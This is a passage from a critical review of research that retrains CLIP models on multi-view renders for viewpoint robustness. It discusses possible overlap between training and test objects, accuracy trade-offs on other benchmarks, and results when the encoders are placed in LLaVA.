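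The large gain on ImageNet-V+ more likely came from training on the same objects. MVCap includes IM3D, the set of 1,000 synthetic objects that apparently also supplied ImageNet-V+, and the paper doesn't mention removing them. In the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, AlexNet also improved mainly on its training objects. The ImageNet-V+ scores are therefore poor evidence of how well the training works on unfamiliar objects.

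Six of the seven models improved on the photographs. The exception, MetaCLIP ViT-L/14, had the highest starting accuracy on all four tests and got slightly worse on both sets of photographs. MVCap mixes renders with MVImgNet frames, so the results don't show which of the two produced the gains.

The training objective mattered more than the added images. For OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, ordinary training on the new images and captions raised average accuracy on the four viewpoint tests by 2.6 points, while the full method, including the step that brings distant views together, raised it by 8.9 points. Choosing the most distant views was only slightly better than choosing views at random. For OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, the average was 52.6% with the most distant views and 51.5% with random ones.

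The improvement on viewpoint tests came with lower accuracy on other tests. Ruan and colleagues report that OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 lost an average of 2.6 points on five tests of other unusual images, including a fall from 61.0% to 50.3% on ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions of objects. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.0%.

The researchers also put the retrained version of OpenAI's CLIP into LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, and measured how often its descriptions were close enough in meaning to the correct label. For the smaller LLaVA, the rate rose from 32.1% to 41.0% on the renders in ImageNet-V+ and from 58.7% to 59.1% on the photographs in OOD-CV (Pose). The larger LLaVA gained 8.4 points on the renders and 1.1 on the photographs. LLaVA's own training may limit how much it benefits from a better encoder, but the objects in ImageNet-V+ were probably familiar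 here too, so the larger gain on renders may again have little to do with rendering.
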